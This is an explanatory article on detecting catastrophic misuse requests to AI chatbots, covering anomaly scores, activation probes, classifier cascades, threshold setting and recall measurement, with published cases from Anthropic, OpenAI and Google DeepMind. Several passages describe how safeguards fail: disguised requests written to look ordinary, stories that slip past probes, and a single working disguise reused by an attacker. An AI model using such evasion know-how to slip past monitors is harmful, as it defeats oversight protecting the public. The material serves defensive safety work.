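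A second stage then removes common false alarms and groups what remains, and staff review around 50 cases a week. This stage cut false positives about 185-fold, but in two instances it also discarded most of the true positives. Staff could not keep up without it, but it may discard a dangerous case that the first monitor flagged. A company should therefore have people read a small random sample of what the second stage discards, as well as what it passes on.

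thezvi criticizes Anthropic for leaving steps in which Claude uses no tools out of this monitoring, and argues that no kind of output should be completely safe from review. The same applies to weapons requests. A rule that exempts short conversations or trusted customers saves a great deal of effort, but anyone who works out the rule can stay inside it. Reviewing even a tiny random share of the exempt traffic makes that riskier.

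### Real cases that do not look like textbook examples

In September 2026, Anthropic published five biological cases from real traffic, which give some idea of what a successful search finds. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Work | What happened at the classifier | What else drew attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function research on chikungunya | It blocked the grant application | A link to a military institute, and a platform that evaded regional limits |
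| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | It kept the work off stronger models | Access from an unsupported region through US servers, under an auto-generated username |
| A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | It did not block the work | One account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| A collection of venom molecules, with software to optimize them | It let most of the work through | Evasion of regional limits, and a state-supported program |
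| Computer redesign of toxins | It let most of the work through | Instructions to keep the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports |

None of these scientists asked for a weapon. The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks, mostly about study design, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged the help largely clerical. Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The application's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

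A classifier trained on synthetic requests from novices would be unlikely to flag this work. Anthropic says the lack of flags in the venom and toxin cases was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. By that standard these exchanges are negatives, even though Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate and publish them.

That makes them hard to use as training data. Labeling the venom project as positive would teach the classifier to flag drug discovery, and labeling it as negative would teach it to allow such work no matter who is doing it. Two separate labels would work better, one for the content of the exchange and another for what investigators learned about the account. The classifier can be trained on the content label, and the account label can be used to help decide who gets access. Anthropic similarly argues that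 it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

Reviewers often need to look at more than an individual message. In one of Anthropic's non-biological cases, a buyer for Russian defense customers used Claude to obtain restricted goods through other countries. Each request for a price or a supplier looked ordinary, and the scheme was visible only across the account. The invented service's reviewers might learn more from 100 account histories than from 1,000 separate exchanges. An account is not always the right unit either, since the orthopoxvirus account mixed the work of more than a dozen people.

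Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This suggests that a link to such an institution is, by itself, weak evidence that a request is dangerous. The count does not give a base rate for dangerous requests, because Anthropic searched a selected group and counted projects instead of exchanges.

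The way Anthropic found the cases limits what we can learn from them. Several drew attention partly because the users evaded regional restrictions, and a scientist doing identical work from a supported country would not have shown that sign. The thousands of messages in the avian influenza case also all came from one person working on one project, so they would add little variety to a training set.

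### How to score strangeness

All the methods so far, apart from random sampling, require some idea of what a dangerous request looks like. Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection, requires only a large sample of ordinary traffic. It scores each new exchange by how much it differs from that sample, in the hope that new kinds of danger will score highly.

A density score uses a model that estimates the probability *p*(*x*) of an exchange *x*. The anomaly score is usually −log *p*(*x*), so improbable exchanges score higher. For text, the obvious choice is a language model, but long messages are less probable than short ones because they contain more words, and typos or rare names also raise the score. Dividing by length helps correct for message length but not for typos or rare names.

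High probability does not guarantee that an example is typical, either. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. Yet 100 heads in a row would be very strange, since about ten tails are normal. A density score would rank it as the least suspicious sequence. Similarly, a bland or repetitive message could hide something unusual and still get a low anomaly score.

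Distance scores avoid estimating the probability of the text itself. They represent each exchange as a list of numbers *x*, such as an embedding, and measure how far it is from ordinary exchanges. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

D(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

*μ* is the average of the ordinary exchanges, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The superscript T turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, shrinks differences in directions where ordinary traffic varies a lot and enlarges them where it varies little.

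Suppose each exchange is described by two numbers, its length and how technical it is. Both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so technical exchanges are usually long. A long, technical exchange at (2, 2) and a short, technical one at (−2, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is much larger because a short, technical exchange goes against the correlation, but the exchange may still be harmless, such as a brief question from a chemist.

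Real traffic has no single center, because programming questions and love letters are both normal. A developer can group the traffic, compute a separate average for each group, and use the distance to the nearest average. Embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes many examples. With too few, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and developers have to simplify it or add a small constant to its diagonal.

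One-class models learn a boundary around ordinary examples. A one-class support vector machine leaves at most a chosen share of them, such as 0.1%, outside the boundary. A neural version learns a function *f* that maps ordinary exchanges close to a fixed point *c* by minimizing the average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *c*‖², and the same squared distance is the anomaly score. The developer has to prevent *f* from mapping every input to *c*, which would make every score zero.

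Some developers also train with auxiliary outliers, which are examples from outside ordinary traffic. They choose a loss that is small when the model gives ordinary exchanges low anomaly scores and outliers high ones:

total loss = loss on ordinary exchanges + *λ* × loss on outliers

In this formula, *λ* sets how much the outliers count. The method works best when future dangerous requests resemble the outliers more than they resemble ordinary traffic. Using random web pages or foreign-language text as outliers would teach the model to detect changes of subject or language, which seldom make a request dangerous. Synthetic weapons requests would be more relevant, but the model would then be close to an ordinary classifier trained on synthetic positives and would miss the same kinds of requests.

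Any of these scores can use the protected model's internal activations instead of a separate embedding, which adds little computation. Activations may also reflect a request's meaning better than its wording does, so a request in an unfamiliar disguise might still produce familiar activations. But activations also carry information about style, format and language, and an anomaly score doesn't distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

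Even a detector trained on harmful examples can perform worse on unfamiliar prompts. Fomin's activation probes lost 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points of AUC on datasets held out of training. An anomaly score is trained without harmful examples, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

### The strangest 0.1%

A drop of that size matters a lot when reviewers can read only a small fraction of the traffic. Suppose the invented service flags the strangest 0.1% of its 100 million daily exchanges, or 100,000 a day, and dangerous exchanges are 100 times as common in that group as in the traffic as a whole. Even with such an impressive detector, only one in 100,000 flagged exchanges would be dangerous, so reviewers would have to read all of them to find one of the day's ten dangerous exchanges. At five minutes each, this would take more than 1,000 people.

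The table below shows what different AUCs would mean for the same service if anomaly scores for harmless and dangerous exchanges each followed a bell curve, with the same spread but different averages. The highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless traffic would then begin 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average.

| AUC of the anomaly score | Dangerous exchanges in the strangest 0.1% | Exchanges read per dangerous one found |
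|---|---|---|
| 0.50, no better than chance | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 610,000 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 58% | 17,000 |

The 100-fold example corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90, which many papers would present as a good result. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90, within the range Fomin found, would cut the share of dangerous exchanges that land in the strangest 0.1% from 58% to 10%. Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, especially at the extremes, so a company would have to measure that share directly, but it lacks the real dangerous exchanges needed to do so.

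The table may still be too optimistic, because unusual exchanges aren't necessarily dangerous. The strangest 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic would probably include invented languages, corrupted files, rare dialects and people testing how the model responds to nonsense, and might also include odd questions from ordinary scientists. If the company blocked unusual exchanges instead of only reviewing them, people who write in uncommon languages would be harmed most.

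Disguised requests are written to look ordinary. The orthopoxvirus request looked like a grant application, a kind of document Claude often handles. If dangerous requests look more ordinary than the average harmless one, they will be rarer among the strangest exchanges than in the traffic as a whole, and random sampling would find them more efficiently. Some jailbreaks look bizarre, but an attacker who knows that the company reviews strange text can choose a plainer approach.

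### Where anomaly scores still help

Reviewers can use anomaly scores to look for new groups of similar exchanges instead of single dangerous ones. If the service sorted its 100,000 strangest exchanges into 2,000 groups and reviewers read three from each, they would read 6,000 instead of 100,000. Ten people could do that in about six days. They might find a new jailbreak spreading among users, or a kind of laboratory work that the training data left out. A lone attacker's request would form a group of one or be absorbed into a larger group, so this method works only for behavior that many people share or one person repeats.

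Anomaly detection may work better on accounts than on individual texts. The orthopoxvirus application was unremarkable, but the account that sent it had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated people. An anomaly score based on message volume, variety of subjects and login locations could flag such an account without any assessment of the biology. It would also flag shared office accounts and automated software, so a high score should lead to a closer look rather than a ban.

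Anomaly detection can also help decide which exchanges to send to a stronger classifier. A lightweight classifier's low score is less reliable when an exchange is unlike anything in its training data. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade that already passed about 10% of traffic to its second stage, so also passing on the most unusual 0.1% would increase the second stage's work by at most 1%. No person has to read those exchanges, and users see no difference unless the stronger classifier flags them. The benefit depends on whether the stronger classifier can recognize harmful exchanges that the lightweight one misses.

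Anomaly scores can also reveal drift, a gradual or sudden change in traffic. If the average score rises after a company launches a product for laboratories, the classifier's training data probably no longer represents its users. The developer can then collect new harmless examples before false positives increase. This method needs no examples of catastrophic requests, because it compares one month's ordinary traffic with another's.

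The simplest form of anomaly detection tracks how many flags each source of traffic produces. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic, Anthropic's 133 million contractor exchanges would have produced roughly 66,500 flags, or about 200 a day. They produced none for eleven months. An alert for any large source of traffic that stops producing flags could have exposed the gap within days.

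## Training the classifier and setting its threshold

Once a developer has examples, it must train a classifier on them and choose the score at which the system acts. Both steps are harder because catastrophic requests are so rare. Even an exchange that scores close to the maximum can be almost certainly harmless.

### Prompting a large model or training a small one

The quickest way to get a classifier is to prompt a general-purpose language model, with no training. The developer gives the model the written policy and an exchange, and asks whether the exchange breaks the policy. To change the definition, the developer only has to edit the prompt.

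OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models for safety classification that take a developer's policy as input and output their reasoning before a verdict. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labeled examples. The models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI recommends policy-reading models when a harm is new or changing, or when developers have too few examples, and catastrophic requests fit these conditions well.

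The same announcement says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still perform better. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the models describes a test in which they had to apply several policies to each item and get every label right. The larger open model did this for 46.3% of items, the general model OpenAI made it from for 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. This is a harsh standard, but the results show that a model given a policy can still apply it unreliably.

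The other drawback of prompting a large model is that it takes more computation. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, or with 32 worked examples. The small trained classifiers added the fewest refusals on real traffic and used the least computation, though they still added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model. More examples in the prompt improved Sonnet's performance, but Sonnet has to process them again for each exchange unless the system can cache them.

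A prompted model may also return only a verdict, which leaves the developer no threshold to adjust. The prompted Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* had this limitation, and the Google DeepMind researchers tried eight other prompts without a significant improvement. Developers can still get a score from a prompted model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) gave a model two possible endings, one labeling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from their relative probabilities. A trained classifier already produces a score, so a company that can tolerate only one flag in every 2,000 exchanges can set its threshold to meet that limit.

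### Giving the rare class more weight

If a developer trained a classifier on the invented service's traffic in its natural proportions, only one example in ten million would be positive. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its scores are, and a classifier that labeled every request harmless would already have a very low average loss.

Developers can resample the data by repeating positives or discarding negatives. They can also use class weighting, which makes errors on positives count for more:

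loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ [*w* × *y* × log *p* + (1 − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)]

Here *N* is the number of examples, *y* is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, *p* is the classifier's score, and *w* is the weight. Setting *w* to 1,000 has the same effect on the total loss as copying every positive 1,000 times. Neither method adds information, and a large model that sees the same 50 positives thousands of times may memorize them. With synthetic data, a developer can generate as many positives as negatives, and so can choose the balance between the classes.

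All these methods raise the scores. If a classifier learns perfectly from weighted data, the odds it gives for an exchange are *w* times the true odds. The ranking of exchanges stays the same, so this does no harm if the developer sets the threshold afterward, but the scores can't be read as probabilities.

### What a score of 0.99 means

A standard correction converts a score into a probability for real traffic. Let *s* be the score, *π* the share of positives in the training data after any weighting, and *β* the base rate. Then:

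odds of danger = [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] × [*β* ÷ (1 − *β*)] ÷ [*π* ÷ (1 − *π*)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives an exchange a score of 0.99. The score corresponds to odds of 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. The base rate of one in ten million multiplies those odds by about 0.0000001, and the equal training classes multiply them by 1. The resulting odds are 0.0000099, so the exchange has about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. For an even chance, the score would have to be about 0.9999999.

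One in 100,000 is also roughly the probability of danger at which flagging becomes worthwhile under the invented costs used earlier, of $1 for a mistaken refusal and $100,000 in expected harm for answering a dangerous exchange. With those costs, the service should flag exchanges that score above about 0.99, even though nearly all of them are innocent.

The correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mixture, and that real positives and negatives resemble the training examples and differ only in their proportions. Both assumptions can fail, because neural networks are often overconfident, real attackers may not write like a generator, and developers deliberately fill the training set with hard negatives. Checking the one-in-100,000 figure directly would require labeling several hundred thousand exchanges with scores near 0.99. Reviewers can use the correction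 as a reminder that a score of 0.99 may not mean a 99% probability, but it is too unreliable for setting a threshold.

### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

A more dependable method starts with ordinary conversations, which a company has plenty of. The developer scores a large sample of them, decides what share the company can tolerate flagging, and sets the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. The developer then runs the classifier on the test positives to measure recall at this threshold.

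The table shows the tradeoff for the invented service, assuming that scores for harmless and dangerous exchanges follow bell curves of equal width. The curves are spaced to give the 95% recall and 0.05% false-positive rate of the original example.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Recall | False flags per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 99.5% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 96.7% | 10,300 |
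| 0.05% | 50,000 | 95.0% | 5,300 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 88.8% | 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 74.9% | 130 |

Doubling the rate from 0.05% to 0.1% adds 50,000 false flags a day and catches one more catastrophic request about every six days. With the invented costs, the extra false flags would cost $50,000 a day, and the extra catches would prevent about $17,000 of expected harm a day. The best rate would be about 0.034%.

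That answer depends on the chance that one dangerous reply leads to an attack, which nobody can measure. If the chance were ten times lower, the best rate would fall to about 0.0055% and recall to 86%. Choosing a tolerable flag rate doesn't require estimating this chance, but any choice still implies a judgment about how many mistaken refusals are acceptable for each dangerous request caught.

The sample of ordinary conversations has to be large. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 would contain two or three flags, too few to set the threshold accurately. A million conversations would contain about 500, enough to estimate the rate to within about 9%.

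Sharma and colleagues used this approach in 2025. They tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most test jailbreaks within three limits:

- On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public set of real chats, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate.
- On single-turn queries from WildChat, the whole system's false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
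- On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

A 5% false-positive rate would produce five million false flags a day in the hypothetical service. In practice the classifiers added far fewer refusals, raising the refusal rate on Claude's traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak test set, so the recall they measured on it may be slightly too high.

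In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used a much stricter setting, a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Systems calibrated this way refused 0.036% to 0.073% of Claude's production traffic, so WildChat is only a rough guide to how often a classifier will flag a company's own users. It still lets researchers compare classifiers at the same setting.

A company can also make each false positive less disruptive and then accept more of them. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. It acknowledges that this inconveniences innocent users, so it lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

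### Specialists disappear in the average

A classifier can have a low average flag rate and still wrongly flag a large share of the exchanges in a small group. Suppose one in 10,000 of the invented service's exchanges is a graduate-level chemistry question, and the classifier wrongly flags 26% of them, the rate that Sharma and colleagues found on questions of this kind. Those errors would account for 2,600 of the 50,000 false flags a day. Eliminating all of them would lower the overall flag rate only from 0.0500% to 0.0474%, which the company might not notice.

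The chemists would notice the refusals. If the flags were independent, someone who asked ten such questions would have a 95% chance of being refused at least once.

Two classifiers with the same average refusal rate can also differ in how often they flag specialists' requests. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated a linear probe and separate classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

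Google DeepMind's researchers chose the threshold for each of their cyberattack probes by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates. They gave false positives on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of 2. They accepted occasional mistakes on the security questions but wanted almost none on ordinary prompts. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and 11.5% of longer conversations about security.

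A company can set a separate limit for each specialist group and measure it on that group's conversations. But a limit for biologists may force a higher threshold on biology questions generally, which would help an attacker who poses as a biologist. Giving verified researchers their own threshold avoids some of this problem if the verification works.

### Inside Constitutional Classifiers++

The system that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 combines exchange classification, a linear probe and a cascade. Exchange classification needed no special training. The researchers took a classifier they had trained to read prompts and ran it on the prompt and reply together. This used 50% more compute than the older pair of input and output classifiers because a larger model had to check the reply.

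The probe reduces that cost. As the protected model reads and writes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces activations at every layer. The probe combines all of them into one score:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

In this formula, *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. A score above zero means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The researchers estimated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

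One odd word can produce a high score, and because the system stops a reply as soon as the score crosses the threshold, a single spike could block a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Windows much shorter or longer than this worked less well. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

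The labels create another difficulty. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with the same polite question as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that question as suspicious. The researchers solved this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

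loss = Σ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, *z̄*ₜ), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ ÷ *τ*) ÷ Σ exp(*z̄*ᵤ ÷ *τ*)

The second sum runs over every scored position *u* in the exchange. The term ℓ is the usual loss for one score, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The researchers set *τ* to 1.

For example, an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions has weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, because the probe's score is high where the harm appears and the low scores on the harmless opening add almost nothing. A plain average over the three positions would give a loss of 2.7 and push the opening scores up. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the end gives a loss of 3.0, about three times what a plain average would give.

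Sharma and colleagues had dealt with the same difficulty by gradually switching during training from the score at each position to the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues found that the smoothed, softmax-weighted version stopped more attacks.

In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

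*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For example, if the probe gave 4 and the classifier gave −2, the final score would be 1.3. Combining the two helps because they make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. It used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

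| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Part of the saving in compute comes from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which had already cut compute by a factor of three before the design changed. The production system also refused more traffic than the two previous systems, though red teams found fewer serious weaknesses per query in it.

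At these rates, the hypothetical service would escalate 5.5 million exchanges a day to the larger classifier and flag 50,000 of them, or one in 110. If the probe escalated 98% of the dangerous exchanges, about one in 560,000 escalated exchanges would be dangerous, 18 times the share in all traffic.

### A cascade cannot recover early misses

The larger classifier never sees what the probe lets through, so the recall of a cascade is a product:

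cascade recall = share of positives escalated × share of escalated positives flagged

If the probe escalates 98% of dangerous exchanges and the final decision flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. Even a perfect larger classifier could only raise this to 98%. If a disguise fooled the probe half the time, the cascade would catch at most half of the requests that used it.

When developers multiply the two stages' recalls, they should measure the larger classifier's recall only on positives that the probe has escalated. If they measured 95% on all the test positives instead, the cascade's recall could be from 93% to 95%. It would be 93% if the two stages missed entirely different exchanges, and 95% if the larger classifier also missed everything the probe missed.

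The remedy is to set the early threshold low. For the cascade without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that escalated the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. Escalating twice as much traffic would roughly double the cost of running the larger classifier, but it would not have to increase refusals because the final threshold could stay strict. Even a low early threshold can miss a new kind of dangerous request, which may score well below all the positives used to choose the threshold.

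Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It classifies prompts below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Google DeepMind also reports that a cascade of the probe and Flash can outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Blocking prompts on the probe's score alone saves computation, but when attacks are very rare, most of the prompts above even a high threshold may be harmless, and the larger model can't correct these mistakes because it never receives the prompts.

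McKenzie and colleagues instead sent their larger model the examples whose probe scores were closest to the median. That made sense for their test sets because half the examples were positives, so the uncertain cases were near the median. In the invented service, the median exchange is ordinary, so this rule would send recipes and homework to the larger model and leave the most suspicious exchanges to the probe.

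### OpenAI's topic classifier and safety reasoner

OpenAI's cascade starts with a topic classifier, which screens only for subject matter. A reasoning model then assesses whether the content is dangerous. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes that model as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

The topic classifier's task is easier than that of Anthropic's probe, which has to distinguish attacks from ordinary questions. Conversations about biology or cybersecurity are common, so OpenAI can train and test the classifier on real examples. The classifier can also forward a kind of dangerous biology question that nobody anticipated, as long as the question is recognizably about biology. Anthropic's probe might score the same question as harmless because it looks like ordinary research.

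A topic classifier is weakest against requests that hide their subject. OpenAI reported 96.0% recall for biology, so about 4% of biology content would never reach the reasoning model. These misses would matter little if they were mostly conversations that barely touched on biology, but a great deal if they included disguised requests.

The reasoning model uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of the total in some launches. For a new model, OpenAI usually starts with strict policies and a lot of computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some cases, the reasoning model runs alongside the conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

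With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added classifiers that monitor the Sol and Terra models' activations on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now all use some form of activation classifier.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Probes need little enough compute to run on all traffic, but a probe in a cascade limits what the whole system can catch. Two studies tested probes on data that differed from their training data, as real dangerous requests probably would.

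McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They used only synthetic training examples and tested the probes on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models, and they used about a millionth of the compute.

At a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither could work alone on the invented service, where a 1% false-positive rate is already far too high. The researchers concluded that probes could still be useful as a filter at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, where they catch far more of these cases. That would send 20 to 40 million of the service's exchanges to a larger model every day,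 several times what Anthropic's probe escalates.

Single words caused some of the mistakes. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the test setting, half of them high-stakes, improved the results. A company looking for catastrophic requests could easily collect 16 harmless examples, but probably not 16 catastrophic ones.

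Google DeepMind's researchers trained their probes mostly on short prompts about cyberattacks. They tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The table gives some of the results.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
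| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The plain linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages scores over every token. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 points higher than the rest, they raise the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasize, but after training on short text it also missed most of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute.

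The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. It handled long prompts well without having trained on any. It missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as the prompted Gemini model missed. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense, but their findings guided the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

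The moving-average probe in the table, which is the closest to Anthropic's, flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. Anthropic's probe may do better because it also uses activations from every layer and the softmax-weighted loss. Its 5.5% escalation rate on live traffic suggests that false alarms are manageable overall. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on recorded attacks, they cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the extreme lengths at which Google's simpler probes failed.

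## Measuring recall when real positives are almost absent

When a company reports that its classifier has 95% recall, it usually means only that the classifier caught 95% of the dangerous requests in a test set. Recall on a test set doesn't measure how much the classifier catches in real traffic or how well it holds up against someone who keeps changing their approach. Cunningham and colleagues published evidence on both.

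| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a fixed test set does the classifier catch? | About 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges | With the best linear probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded |
| How much does it catch in real traffic? | A month of shadow deployment | The production system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which does not reveal its recall |
| How well does it withstand someone who adapts? | An estimated 1,736 hours of live red teaming | Red teamers found one serious vulnerability in the production system |

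Even the 1.4% does not translate directly into recall. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful reply and the classifier misses it. If the 1.4% is a share of all the recorded exchanges, then:

recall = 1 − attack success rate ÷ share of exchanges with a harmful reply

Recall would be 98.6% if every exchange contained a harmful reply, but only 86% if a tenth of them did.

A classifier has no fixed recall against someone who adapts. A person who finds a disguise that gets past the classifier can reuse it for every later request, so recall on that person's requests may be close to zero, whatever it was on the test set. Red teaming measures how much effort it takes to find such a disguise. The methods below mostly address the other two questions.

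### How much a small test can establish

Anthropic tested a nuclear classifier and found 94.8% recall and no false positives, but these figures are uncertain because the test was small. FedScoop reported that it used about 300 prompts. If it used exactly 300, the published percentages imply that about 219 were harmful and 81 were harmless.

This split is an inference. The total cannot have been exactly 300, because no whole number of errors in 300 gives the published accuracy of 96.2%. A test with 231 harmful prompts, of which 12 were missed, and 85 harmless prompts would match all the published figures. The conclusions are nearly the same with either split.

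A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. The simplest formula works badly when recall is near 100%, and gives an interval of zero width when a classifier catches everything. The Wilson interval avoids this:

interval = [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of positives and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.948 and *n* = 219, the interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the classifier could miss between 3% and 9% of prompts like these. Anthropic would have needed roughly 1,800 harmful prompts to narrow the interval to about one percentage point either way.

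A similar calculation puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false positives on *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 81 harmless prompts, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7%.

That limit applies to harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, because the test contained those. If one in 10,000 of the invented service's exchanges were about these subjects, a 3.7% rate would produce 370 false flags a day. Anthropic would have needed about 6,000 harmless prompts on these subjects, with no mistakes, to show that the rate was below 0.05%.

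The rule of three also applies to recall. A classifier that catches all 50 test positives could still miss up to 6% of similar requests.

Both calculations assume independent prompts. The hypothetical red-team set in an earlier section contained 7,000 exchanges but only as much information as 228 independent ones, so its interval would be about as wide as the nuclear classifier's. A developer who uses 7,000 as the sample size would report an interval that is much too narrow.

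A confidence interval covers only the luck of the draw, not any kinds of request that the list of nuclear risk indicators left out.

### Labeling a random sample of traffic

The most direct way to measure recall on real traffic is to label a random sample and see how many of the dangerous exchanges the classifier flagged. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, worked out how many labels this takes:

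labels needed = *G*(1 − *G*) ÷ (*w*² × *ε*)

*G* is the recall, *w* is the standard error the company will accept, and *ε* is the base rate. For a recall of 90%, a standard error of 3 percentage points and the invented service's base rate of one in ten million, the company would need a billion labels. The sample would contain about 100 positives, and the 95% interval would still extend about 6 points in each direction. Ten reviewers who together read 1,000 exchanges a day would need more than 2,700 years to label it.

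The formula for the sample size needed to measure accuracy does not include the base rate, so a company can measure accuracy precisely with a modest sample and still learn almost nothing about recall.

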